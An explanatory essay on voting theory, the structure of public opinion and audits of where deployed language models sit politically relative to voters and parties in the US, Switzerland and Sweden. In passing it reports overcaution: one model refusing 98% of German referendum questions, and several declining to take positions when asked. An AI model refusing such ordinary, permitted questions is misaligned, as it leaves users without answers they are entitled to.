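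Different ways of counting rankings tend to agree too. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it, chose the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases. In *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, Regenwetter (2007) compared the Condorcet, Borda and plurality methods in four five-candidate elections of the American Psychological Association and found more agreement than theorists had led people to expect.

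Plurality results can still badly misrepresent which party has broad support. D66 beat every other party in the 2017 comparison, although it won only 12% of the vote and finished fourth. In Switzerland in 2011, the Swiss People's Party won the most votes but would have lost to each of the other parties head to head. A company that took the largest party's views as the middle of opinion could therefore choose those of the least acceptable party.

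### From a few parties to countless answers

The rarity of cycles among parties doesn't establish that one of a language model's possible answers would beat all the others. A ballot offers a handful of preselected options, while a model can word an answer in countless ways, change its emphasis, or combine one side's position on tax with the other side's on immigration.

Suppose that each of the three camps has a million voters and a party at its ideal point, and that a fourth party is at the mean, (2, 1). The fourth party is nobody's first choice, but it beats each of the other three by two million votes to one million. An election survey would identify it as the Condorcet winner, and the margins are so large that random sampling would almost never change the result. However, a fifth party at (2, 0) would beat the fourth by the same margin, which the survey can't detect because no such party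 exists.

More options also create more opportunities for cycles. Five parties make 10 sets of three, but 100 possible answers make 161,700. If cycles were as rare among these sets as among the parties in Barbaro and Kurella's data, about 100 of the sets would be cyclic. That figure is only illustrative, because many answers would be so alike that people had no preference between them, and some cycles would involve only unpopular answers and leave a Condorcet winner above them. But cycles could also be more common among answers than among parties, because parties mostly differ in ways that voters recognise as left or right, and because a critic can word an alternative to split an existing majority.

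A winning party is also a poor guide to majority opinion on individual questions. Voters may like the party for its leader or its record in government, and the Ostrogorski paradox means that its policies may not be the ones most people prefer. Knowing that D66 was the Condorcet winner doesn't tell a designer what most Dutch people think about euthanasia or income tax.

The election evidence is more useful to a company that has narrowed its choice to a few drafts. If it asked people to compare five drafts in pairs, and the drafts differed mainly in how far left or right they were, one of them would probably beat the other four. The company could then truthfully say that a majority preferred this draft to each alternative it had tested, although a critic could still write a sixth draft that might beat it.

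## Opinion surveys: how many dimensions opinion has, and whose centre counts

Black's theorem could still cover many issues if people's opinions on all of them lay along one line. You could then predict someone's views on immigration and abortion from their view on taxes, and whoever was in the middle on one issue would be in the middle on the others. An approximate line would also help, because the yolk stays small when opinions lie close to one. Surveys offer some evidence of how close to a line real opinion is.

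### How researchers count dimensions

The simplest method is principal component analysis. A researcher codes each answer as a number and finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first component captures nearly all the variation, opinion is close to one-dimensional.

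Suppose a survey has k questions, and every pair of questions has the same non-negative correlation r. If each question counts equally, the first principal component captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. For four questions, that is 25% if the answers are uncorrelated, 62.5% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 1.

The result depends heavily on what the survey asks. Suppose a survey has four questions with unrelated answers, one of them about taxes. Adding three rewordings of the tax question can make opinion look much more one-dimensional without any change in people's views. If people answer all four versions the same way, the first component captures 4/7 of the variation, or 57%.

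An ideal-point model instead assumes that a person's position on a hidden scale influences each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the probability that someone gives the conservative answer is Λ(β(x − α)), where x is the person's position on a left–right scale, α is the position at which either answer is equally likely, β measures how sharply the question separates left from right, and Λ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. If α is 1 and β is 2, a person at 2 gives the conservative answer 88% of the time and a person at 0 gives it 12% of the time. If β is only 0.2, these figures are 55% and 45%, so a person's position does little to predict their answer to that question.

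Software that fits a scale to a survey's answers gives every respondent a position on that scale, even when the scale explains very little of what they think.

### How much one scale explains

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people don't organise their opinions along a left–right line. As Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) recount in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Converse found that in American samples from the 1950s, a person's position on one issue usually didn't predict their positions on others.

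Some later researchers replied that random mistakes in survey answers weaken every correlation and could hide well-organised views. Broockman (2015) tested this in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* by asking a group of Americans the same questions twice, several weeks apart. If random mistakes were the explanation, two answers to the same question should correlate about as weakly as answers to different questions. The average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues, which suggests that people had lasting opinions on individual issues that their other opinions didn't predict.

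In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan used Broockman's data to quantify this. The data covered 13 policy questions, answered by 1,137 people in a first survey and by 513 of them again in a second. Their model treats each answer as the sum of three parts: the person's position on a left–right scale multiplied by a weight for that question, a stable personal leaning on that issue alone, and a part that changes from one survey to the next. Ideology's share of the variation is the variance of the left–right part divided by the total variance.

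On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in survey answers, stable personal leanings for 42% and instability for 45%. Ideology's share rose to 24% when a second ideological scale was added. Its share was highest on questions about the size of government, such as taxes and Medicare. Views on immigration and marijuana were stable, but people's left–right positions hardly predicted them.

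These figures would change with other issues or answer options. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to left, right or no change, ideology's share rose to 20%, because people were more consistent about the direction they wanted policy to move than about how far. The share was also higher among people who knew more about politics (23%) than among those who knew less (12%). In a similar survey of state legislators, it was 55%. A company that learned about public opinion mainly from politicians would greatly overestimate how one-dimensional it is.

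Other researchers see more order in people's views. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that accounts of public opinion exaggerate its instability and incoherence. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2026 book based on repeated surveys of the same people in Britain, takes a middle position. It finds that ideology explains an important part of opinion, but that personal combinations of views are also widespread and affect how people vote.

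Opinion with many dimensions can still balance around a central point, so none of this shows that the yolk is large. The model Lauderdale and colleagues use can't test for that balance, because it assumes that all three parts of an answer follow normal distributions, which are always balanced. But the low figure for ideology does mean a company can't assume a median exists just because people talk about left and right.

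### Whether economic and cultural views line up

The labels "left" and "right" usually combine economic views, about redistribution and the government's role in the economy, with cultural views, about issues such as sexual morality and immigration. Malka and colleagues examined how the two are related in 229 national samples from 99 countries.

Malka and colleagues found that it was uncommon for right-wing economic views to go with right-wing cultural views. More often, people with traditional cultural views wanted more economic protection, and people with liberal cultural views wanted freer markets. This pattern was especially common in post-communist and less developed countries, and among people who paid little attention to politics. They suggest that people who want security may look for it both in traditional norms and in the welfare state, unless they learn from political debate that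 those positions belong to opposite sides.

Either pattern, if strong enough, would give a country a median, whichever way its line slopes. But a scale that orders Americans sensibly may be almost useless in a country where the two kinds of opinion are correlated in the opposite direction. If a company pools the two countries, their lines cross, and the combined population's opinion has two dimensions even if each country's has one.

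British opinion seems far from fitting on a single left-right line. According to PoliticsHome, about half of British voters over the last three decades have been economically right-wing but culturally liberal, or the reverse. If each axis divided voters in half, that is the share we would expect from unrelated economic and cultural views. In nine other Western European countries the share was just under 30%, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 under the same assumption. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

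There is also evidence that policy opinion has a common structure. Enke (2020) finds that people's views on different policy issues correlate in strikingly similar ways throughout the West, and attributes this partly to differences in how far people's altruism and trust extend beyond those close to them.

In *Why the Political World is Flat*, McMurray (2019) argues that logical links between issues can make politics one-dimensional. In this theory, voters all want what is best for the group but disagree about what that is. Someone who thinks government spending can end a recession has reason to think monetary stimulus can too, because both beliefs follow from the same view of the economy.

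In the two-issue version, each voter has a piece of evidence about each issue, s₁ and s₂. If the correct answers to the two issues have correlation r, the voter's best guess about the first is proportional to s₁ + r·s₂, and the best guess about the second to s₂ + r·s₁. In the only stable outcome, the two candidates take opposite sides along the line that follows this correlation. Even a tiny correlation produces this outcome, and the candidates then behave as though the correlation were perfect.

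McMurray cites findings that one dimension correctly predicts almost 90% of votes in Congress and fits nearly 90% of the positions of 80 parties in 17 countries. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14% for American citizens, because if a vote splits 70 to 30, predicting that everyone votes with the majority is already right 70% of the time.

The theory also implies that candidates are more one-dimensional than voters. If r is 0.3, the candidates are on a line, but the voters' best guesses fill an ellipse a little less than twice as long as it is wide. Public opinion can therefore have two axes even when party politics has one, so a designer who wants the median of public opinion can't find it by taking the midpoint between the parties.

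Two findings count against logic as the main reason some views go together. Malka and colleagues found that the same views don't go together everywhere, as they should if logic connected them. Coppock and Green (2022) changed people's minds on one issue and found no effect on their views on related issues, even in a sample of political elites, though logic should have led them to change those views too. They suggest that elites may hold consistent views because others criticise them when they don't.

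### Centrist scores without centrist opinions

Left–right scores can make a population look moderate when few of its members hold moderate views. Broockman's surveys offered seven policies on each of 12 issues. Option 3 was the typical Democratic position, option 5 the typical Republican one, and option 4 a policy between them. Options 1 and 2 were further left than nearly all Democrats in Congress, and options 6 and 7 further right than most leading Republicans. Here is how four imaginary people might answer on four of the issues:

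| | Taxes | Guns | Immigration | Abortion | Average | Answers of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Hugo | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Jon | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Gail, Hugo and Iris all have averages exactly at the centre, but only Iris holds any centrist opinions. Gail and Hugo disagree strongly about everything. If the survey asked only whether each person leaned left or right, Jon would appear as conservative as possible, although all of Jon's positions are close to the middle.

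The average also doesn't determine the median answers. If 60% of a population answered like Gail and 40% like Hugo, everyone's score would be 4, but the median answers would be Gail's: 1, 7, 6 and 2. If a model took option 4 on every issue because the public was "centrist", a majority would vote against its answer on all four. Audits that score language models on survey questions have the same problem, since a model that answered like Gail would appear moderate.

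In Broockman's data, only 18% of answers on the typical issue were the moderate option, while about 45% were more extreme than either party's usual position. People with middling ideology scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. Broockman concludes that these scores measure how consistently someone takes one side, not how moderate their opinions are. Ahler and Broockman argue in *The Delegate Paradox* that politicians who look polarised may therefore represent their constituents well, and that making them look less polarised would probably make them less representative.

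Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) replied in *Moderates* that many people in the middle really are moderate. Their method relies on the pattern of each person's answers. Suppose three questions are ordered so that anyone on the left–right line who answers one conservatively also answers the later ones conservatively. If L is a liberal answer and C a conservative one, the patterns LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC fit the line, and the other four don't. Someone who answers LLC and someone who answers LCL both give two liberal answers, but a position on the line explains only the first person's views.

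Real answers are less tidy, so their statistical model estimates how likely each person is to belong to one of three types. Ideological people have a position on the line and answer according to the ideal-point formula. Inattentive people choose each answer with probability one-half. Idiosyncratic people have real opinions that don't fit the line, and for each question the model assigns them all the same probability of giving a particular answer.

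Fowler and colleagues classified 72.8% of 285,485 surveyed Americans as ideological, 20.7% as idiosyncratic and 6.5% as inattentive. Near the middle of the scale, ideological people were usually still a majority, but idiosyncratic people made up almost half. In one check, ideological people with middling scores were the most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, as real moderates should be.

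Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also called *Moderates*, showed that this method finds too many ideological people. It places ideological people anywhere along a line but all idiosyncratic people at a single point, because they share the same set of probabilities. Most people are closer to some part of a line than to one point, whatever they believe. If the point is near Gail, it is far from Hugo, who holds the opposite opinions. Hugo's best match is then the middle of the line, so the method counts Hugo as a moderate.

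To measure the problem, they simulated 5,000 people whose views were unrelated across 15 policy areas, along with 10,000 others who were partly or wholly ideological. The method classified about three-quarters of the 5,000 as ideological. They also simulated surveys that had the same correlations as the real ones but generated everyone's answers by a single process. The share of people the method classified as ideological was still about the same as Fowler and colleagues had found.

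The 72.8% figure is therefore not good evidence that most Americans' opinions fit on one line. But the critique doesn't establish how many real moderates there are, because yes-or-no questions on different issues can't show whether someone's view on any of them is moderate. Broockman's 18% is a more direct measure, but it depends on which policy the researcher chose as option 4, and some people with moderate views may have picked another option by mistake or on a whim. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking people several times about a range of policies on each issue, which would separate settled extreme views from passing ones.

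A newer survey, conducted by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, let people describe their ideal party in their own words, and a language model then sorted the descriptions into five groups. Morris (2026) reports in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* that just 8% of people who called themselves moderate described a moderate party, and uses the data to argue against a strategy of generic centrism for Democrats. The result is weak evidence about policy positions, because someone who wants lower prices went into the "affordability" group even if they would choose the middle option on every issue in Broockman's survey.

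### National medians and a world median

Even if each country had a clear median, a company would still have to decide which one its model should use. The Pew Research Center (2023), in *How People Around the World View Same-Sex Marriage*, reported that 92% of adults in Sweden supported legal same-sex marriage, compared with 63% in the United States and 2% in Nigeria. The median answer to a yes-or-no question is the majority's answer, so here it is yes in Sweden and the United States and no in Nigeria.

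Medians can also differ widely between countries on questions with more than two answers. On a 0-to-1 scale of views about sexual morality, Malka and colleagues report averages of 0.944 in Algeria in 2002 and 0.271 in Andorra in 2005. Each average puts a bound on the median. If half of Algerians had been below 0.888, the average would have been below 0.944 even with everyone else at 1. The Algerian median was therefore at least 0.888, and by similar reasoning the Andorran median was at most 0.542. Opinion also changes over time, and Algeria's average had fallen to 0.850 by 2013.

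A designer might try to avoid choosing one country by combining several, but then has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose people in countries P, Q and R rate the acceptability of divorce from 1 (never acceptable) to 5 (always acceptable). P has 10% of the three countries' population, Q has 30% and R has 60%. But 50% of the model's users live in P, 30% in Q and 20% in R. Among paying users, 80% live in P and 20% in Q. Assume that users have the same spread of views as other people in their country.

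| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in P | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 4 |
| People in Q | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3 |
| People in R | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2 |
| All people | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% | 5% | 2 |
| All users | 16% | 20% | 23% | 28% | 13% | 3 |
| Paying users | 10% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 18% | 4 |

The median is 2, 3 or 4 depending on whom the company counts. Counting everyone includes people who don't use the model but may be affected by its influence on others. Counting users gives weight to those who receive its answers, but it also makes the default depend on sales, because a successful launch in R would lower the median even if nobody changed their mind about divorce. Counting only paying users would be hard to defend as a measure of public opinion, though a company could end up close to doing so if it relied on customer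 feedback. Companies make a similar choice when they decide how much weight to give each group of human raters.

On a single issue, the combined median stays within the range of the national medians, however the countries are weighted. With two issues, the combined population may have no median even if every country has one. Suppose everybody in one country agrees with A about tax and immigration, everybody in a second with B, and everybody in a third with C. Each country has a perfect median, but if the countries are equally large, the three together have none.

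A company could set a separate default for each country, using the national median where one exists. It would then tell Swedes and Nigerians different things about the same moral question. It would also have to decide what to tell a Nigerian living in Stockholm, and whether to use a separate median for minorities within a country, such as Catalans in Spain.

### Moral choices in 233 countries and territories

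The largest comparison of moral opinion across countries comes from a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car that couldn't avoid killing somebody and chose between two outcomes, such as hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing three younger passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

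*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin American countries, together with France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other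 two. The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

The clusters mostly agreed about which characters to favour but differed in how strongly they favoured them. When two preferences conflict, their relative strength decides the answer. People in two countries might all want to save the young and to save the greater number, but still disagree about whether a car should hit one child or two pensioners.

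The respondents were volunteers who found the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The results therefore can't identify any country's median. The results are better evidence that countries differ, because the respondents were probably more alike than the populations they came from. A model that used the average of all 39.6 million decisions would give the most weight to the countries whose residents played most often.

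Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the decisions behind any such average into three groups: standing (whose views count, including whether future generations have a say), measurement (how to find out what those people think) and aggregation (how to combine their views into one). Each can change the result by itself. In the divorce example, changing whose views count moves the median from 2 to 4. With Gail and Hugo, the choice of measurement determines whether the public looks centrist or deeply divided. With A, B and C, the aggregation method determines whether the centre is (2, 0), (2, 1) or somewhere else.

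Baum argues that designers have to make these decisions and can't leave them to the AI. If a company asked a model to work out what humanity thinks, the model would first need a rule about whom to count. The company couldn't settle the matter with a vote either, because it would first have to decide who could vote.

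## Where deployed language models stand relative to voters and parties

A company that wants its model to default to the middle of opinion first needs to know where the model stands now. Researchers measure this by giving models political questions or writing tasks and comparing the results with a benchmark. The benchmark might be a quiz, a parliament, a sample of voters or the model's own arguments for each side, and each has a different centre.

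### What a score of zero means

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001, asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. It turns the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. Audits that use it usually place chatbots on the libertarian left. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found the same for most of the eight Gemma and Qwen models they tested. They gave each model the test in 300 set-ups, and the scores depended heavily on the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format. The scores also changed when a model had to explain itself before choosing an answer.

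The quiz's designers set its zero point when they chose the propositions and weights, which have apparently changed little since. It isn't the average opinion of any public. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the unpublished scoring rules by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Switching an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

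In the earlier example, Gail and Iris both scored at the centre despite having very different views. A model can also score there without any consistent views, because random answers average out at zero. So do the answers of a model that always picks the first option, provided the researchers vary the order of the options. The smallest models in the study scored near the origin, perhaps because their answers had little to do with the propositions.

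### Legislators, justices and voters

A designer can avoid an arbitrary zero point by comparing models with real people. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. They gave the models 1,221 bills that Congress had voted on since 2007, 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026, and 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 voters. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a justice or a voter.

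The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress, spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans on the main scale that separates the parties. They looked more liberal compared with Supreme Court justices. All of them were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, though a few were close to the centre of the scale. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average self-identified strong Democrat. The most conservative models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

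Aldahoul and colleagues also describe the models as very liberal on a second scale of congressional voting, which concerns civil rights. The paper is inconsistent about which end of that scale is liberal, so this result is hard to use.

The choice of comparison group can't be the only reason for these differences, because changing the group alone would have left the models in the same order, and their order changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator, close to the centre as a justice, and among the most liberal as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal as a legislator and the most conservative as a voter. The questions and the assigned role must also have affected the answers.

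Bills and court cases may also be poor tests of a model's politics because, as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, descriptions of them rarely make it obvious which side is conservative. A model that can't tell the sides apart will agree with each about equally often and appear moderate, much as random answers land in the middle of the political compass.

### When nobody asks the model to take a side

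The researchers asked models to pretend to be voters and answer "support" or "oppose", which is very different from what a model does by default. Most models gave similar answers without the instruction to pretend, but several refused to take positions when asked to answer as language models.

Aldahoul and colleagues therefore also tested 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in real conversations. They gave the questions to five newer models, and three other models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral. Depending on the model, 64% to 80% of the answers were neutral, 17% to 30% were liberal and 3% to 13% were conservative. The judges were unanimous on only about half to two-thirds of the answers. Still, the results suggest that models that answer like strong Democrats when forced to choose a side usually give neutral answers when they can.

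In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six leading models for balance by asking them political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases. The other models mostly leaned left, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most one-sided. Even Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab presents as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

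In this test, the centre is a way of answering and does not depend on public opinion. A model could describe both sides in every answer and still always recommend the same one. The result also depends on answer length, because a short answer has less room for a second perspective. Somebody also has to decide what the two perspectives are, which is difficult when opinion has more than one dimension.

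A lean that appears only when a model has to choose may not affect users much. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals for three minutes with models that had given particularly liberal or conservative answers on the topic. When the model was told only to stay on topic, its measured lean had no detectable effect on people's opinions. Telling it to argue for one side increased the effect by about 11 percentage points. The conversations were short, though, and people who use a model every day might respond differently.

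### Moderate totals and partisan answers

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models topic by topic, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter was at about 0.30. A company that aimed its model at 0.5, halfway between the two, would therefore place it to the right of the median voter.

Some models resembled Gail. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models the researchers examined closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini the most conservative on climate. If a designer moved such a model's overall score to the centre by making it more conservative on every topic, its answers on policing or abortion could end up further from the median.

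The paper's abstract presents this pattern as the main finding and attributes the models' moderate overall position to strongly partisan answers that offset one another, "much like moderate voters". The survey results in the body of the paper fit that description poorly. About half of the models' positions on individual topics were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican, so there were few strongly conservative positions to offset the strongly liberal ones. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On guns, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

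The consistency figures support the same conclusion. The researchers coded each of the 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated each model's variance. If p is the share of conservative answers, this variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every answer is on the same side.

| | Variance | Approximate split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
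| Average strong partisan | 0.61 | 81% to 19% |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |

By this measure, the average language model is as one-sided as a strong partisan and more one-sided than the median voter. By a second measure, taken from a statistical model of people's positions, language models covered roughly the same range of consistency as voters.

Variance is a crude guide to consistency, because muddled and centrist opinions can produce the same variance. A person exactly in the middle of a left–right scale might give the liberal answer to the 23 questions where the conservative option is furthest right and the conservative answer to the other 23. That person's variance would be 1, the same as for someone who chose answers by tossing a coin. The models' median variance was 0.99 on the Supreme Court cases, where their answers had no clear political direction.

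### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

In Switzerland, models can be compared with six parties instead of two, and with the votes of the whole electorate. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Barmettler compared the models' answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament.

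Which party was closest to the models depended on how Barmettler measured closeness, even with the same set of answers. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But when Barmettler placed the models on a two-dimensional map of the politicians' answers, the models' average position was closest to two parties nearer the centre, the Green Liberals and The Centre. The map captures only about two-thirds of the variation in the politicians' answers, so a party can be near a model on the map without agreeing with it most often.

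For the second test, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. The analysis excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98% of the questions when they were in German and contained only the summary. The Washington Post found this same model the most balanced, so a model that looks balanced in one test can refuse to answer in another.

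On the questionnaire, these eight models usually agreed less with a party the further right it was, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, where Barmettler compared the models' votes with the parties' official recommendations, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with The Centre or the centre-right FDP. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

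Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict whether it would vote with the left or the right in the referendums. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only eight models and their questionnaire positions were very similar. The shift in which parties they agreed with is more convincing, since all eight models moved in the same direction.

### Why the questionnaire doesn't predict the votes

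Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. Left-wing parties recommend a yes vote more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to move towards the centre-right. Suppose a left-wing party supports 70 out of 100 proposals and a centre party supports 50. A model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party 30 times and the centre party 50 times, whatever the proposals are about.

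Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a general bias against change. The other six models voted yes about half the time or somewhat more, so such a bias doesn't explain their results.

The contrast between principles and practice is also less clear than the paper's title implies. One Smartvote question concerns a fairly specific proposal, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the referendum prompts in the main comparison had only a summary. The two tests also covered different proposals, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that models' positions vary widely by topic. A fairer test would present the same proposals in both forms.

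Each referendum result is the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question, so together the results give the issue-by-issue median of the people who voted. GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results, and Grok matched 29. The models' training data might also have affected these scores, since a model trained on news reports about the referendums could score very well without evaluating any of the proposals.

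Barmettler checked for this by comparing referendums held before and after each model's release. Only Command A and Llama had enough later votes to compare. Command A's score fell from 80% to 75% on the later votes, and Llama's fell from 75% to 62.5%. The differences weren't statistically significant, but with only eight later votes per model, the test could have detected only a very large drop. The test also can't explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score.

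Some of the apparent centrism could have come from models having memorized the results. Barmettler argues that memorization wouldn't determine which party a model agreed with, but it would for a model that matched almost every result. If GPT-5.4 voted with the majority 47 times out of 48, the parties it agreed with most must be the ones most often on the winning side, give or take one vote. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the models that matched only 60% to 70% of the results.

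### The nearest party in Sweden

The Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write essays, speeches and social media posts rather than giving them forced choices. It combined 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing each request, which produced 148,302 texts. Another model classified each text on a five-point scale, from wholly in favour of the proposition (+2) to wholly against it (−2), and labelled refusals separately. The researchers compared models with parties using the neutrally worded requests on the 97 issues where they knew the positions of all eight parties in parliament.

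Every model was closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. But the gaps between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model clearly favored one party.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), draws a stronger conclusion than the study does. The study measured each model's average distance from each party. It didn't measure a middle ground among voters or parties, so failing to find a nearest party doesn't show that a model is in the middle.

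The way the researchers coded the positions makes the distances especially hard to interpret. Every party's position on an issue was −2, −1, +1 or +2, because the voting guides that supplied the positions had no neutral option. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would then depend only on how strongly the party had answered:

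| Party's answers | Distance from a perfectly balanced model |
|---|---|
| All mild (−1 or +1) | 1.0 |
| Half mild, half strong | 1.5 |
| All strong (−2 or +2) | 2.0 |

A model with no opinions would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, even if that party was consistently on the left or right. All the distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92, well within the range such a model would produce. This is a particular concern for GPT, which usually wrote neutral texts and was equally close to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party.

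A model can also end up near zero by supporting proposals from both sides. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals come from opposite political camps. No model mostly opposed any of the neutrally worded propositions. Asking a model to write an essay about a proposal may encourage it to argue for that proposal, in which case the selection of proposals will largely determine which parties the model resembles.

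Other reasons for caution are that the researchers released the paper before people had checked the automatic classifications, and that they counted all 97 issues equally, although voters care about some much more than others. The study also compared models only with parties, and as the Ostrogorski paradox shows, the largest party's positions needn't be those of most voters. The researchers note that a similar American study found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that Sweden's more left-wing politics may explain the difference. If so, the same answers could put a model in the middle in Sweden and on the left in the United States.

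### A neutral point between the model's own arguments

*Clash of Languages* dispenses with voters and parties altogether. For each combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, the researchers asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. This produced about 74,000 passages. They located the neutral point of each combination in four steps:

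1. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content have similar numbers.
2. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell that model's ten passages for the position from its ten passages against it, in that language and on that topic.
3. The classifier scores the ten neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for).
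4. The researchers average these scores, and repeat the process with two other kinds of embedding to make the result less dependent on one piece of software.

Each model supplies both of its own extremes, so nobody has to define left and right in 16 languages. The drawback is that the neutral point can move even when the neutral passages stay the same. Suppose passages could be placed on an outside scale from −10 to 10. In English, a model's case for a policy is at 8, its case against is at −8, and its neutral passages are at 0, which is halfway. In Greek, only the case against differs. It is weaker, at −2, which moves the halfway point to 3. The neutral passages are now closer to the case against and score about −0.6, even though a Greek reader would find them just as neutral as before. The score differs because the model argues against the policy less strongly in Greek.

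The measure also can't detect a lean that affects everything a model writes. If all of one model's passages, including both of its argued cases, were three points to the left of another's, the two models would have the same neutral point. The neutral point therefore can't show whether a model is to the left of its users.

Human ratings matched the classifier's scores only roughly. When people rated individual passages on a five-point scale, their ratings correlated with the classifier's at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between human raters. The correlation with the classifier was higher for averages across whole topics, at 0.51 to 0.77.

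### Language, model and wording

*Clash of Languages* then divides the variation in the neutral passages' scores among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including its interactions | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | n/a |

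Language accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A language moves the neutral point one way on democracy and another way on gender, and hardly any of its effect is a general tendency for models to be more favourable in that language. A company therefore couldn't correct for it with a single adjustment per language.

The pattern was fairly similar across models. The average pattern of ten models correlated with the eleventh model's at a mean of 0.61. This could be because the models learned from much the same text in each language. It could also be because they all received the same translated prompts. If the Greek phrase for "border control" sounds harsher than the English one, every model might react to it. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of their translations.

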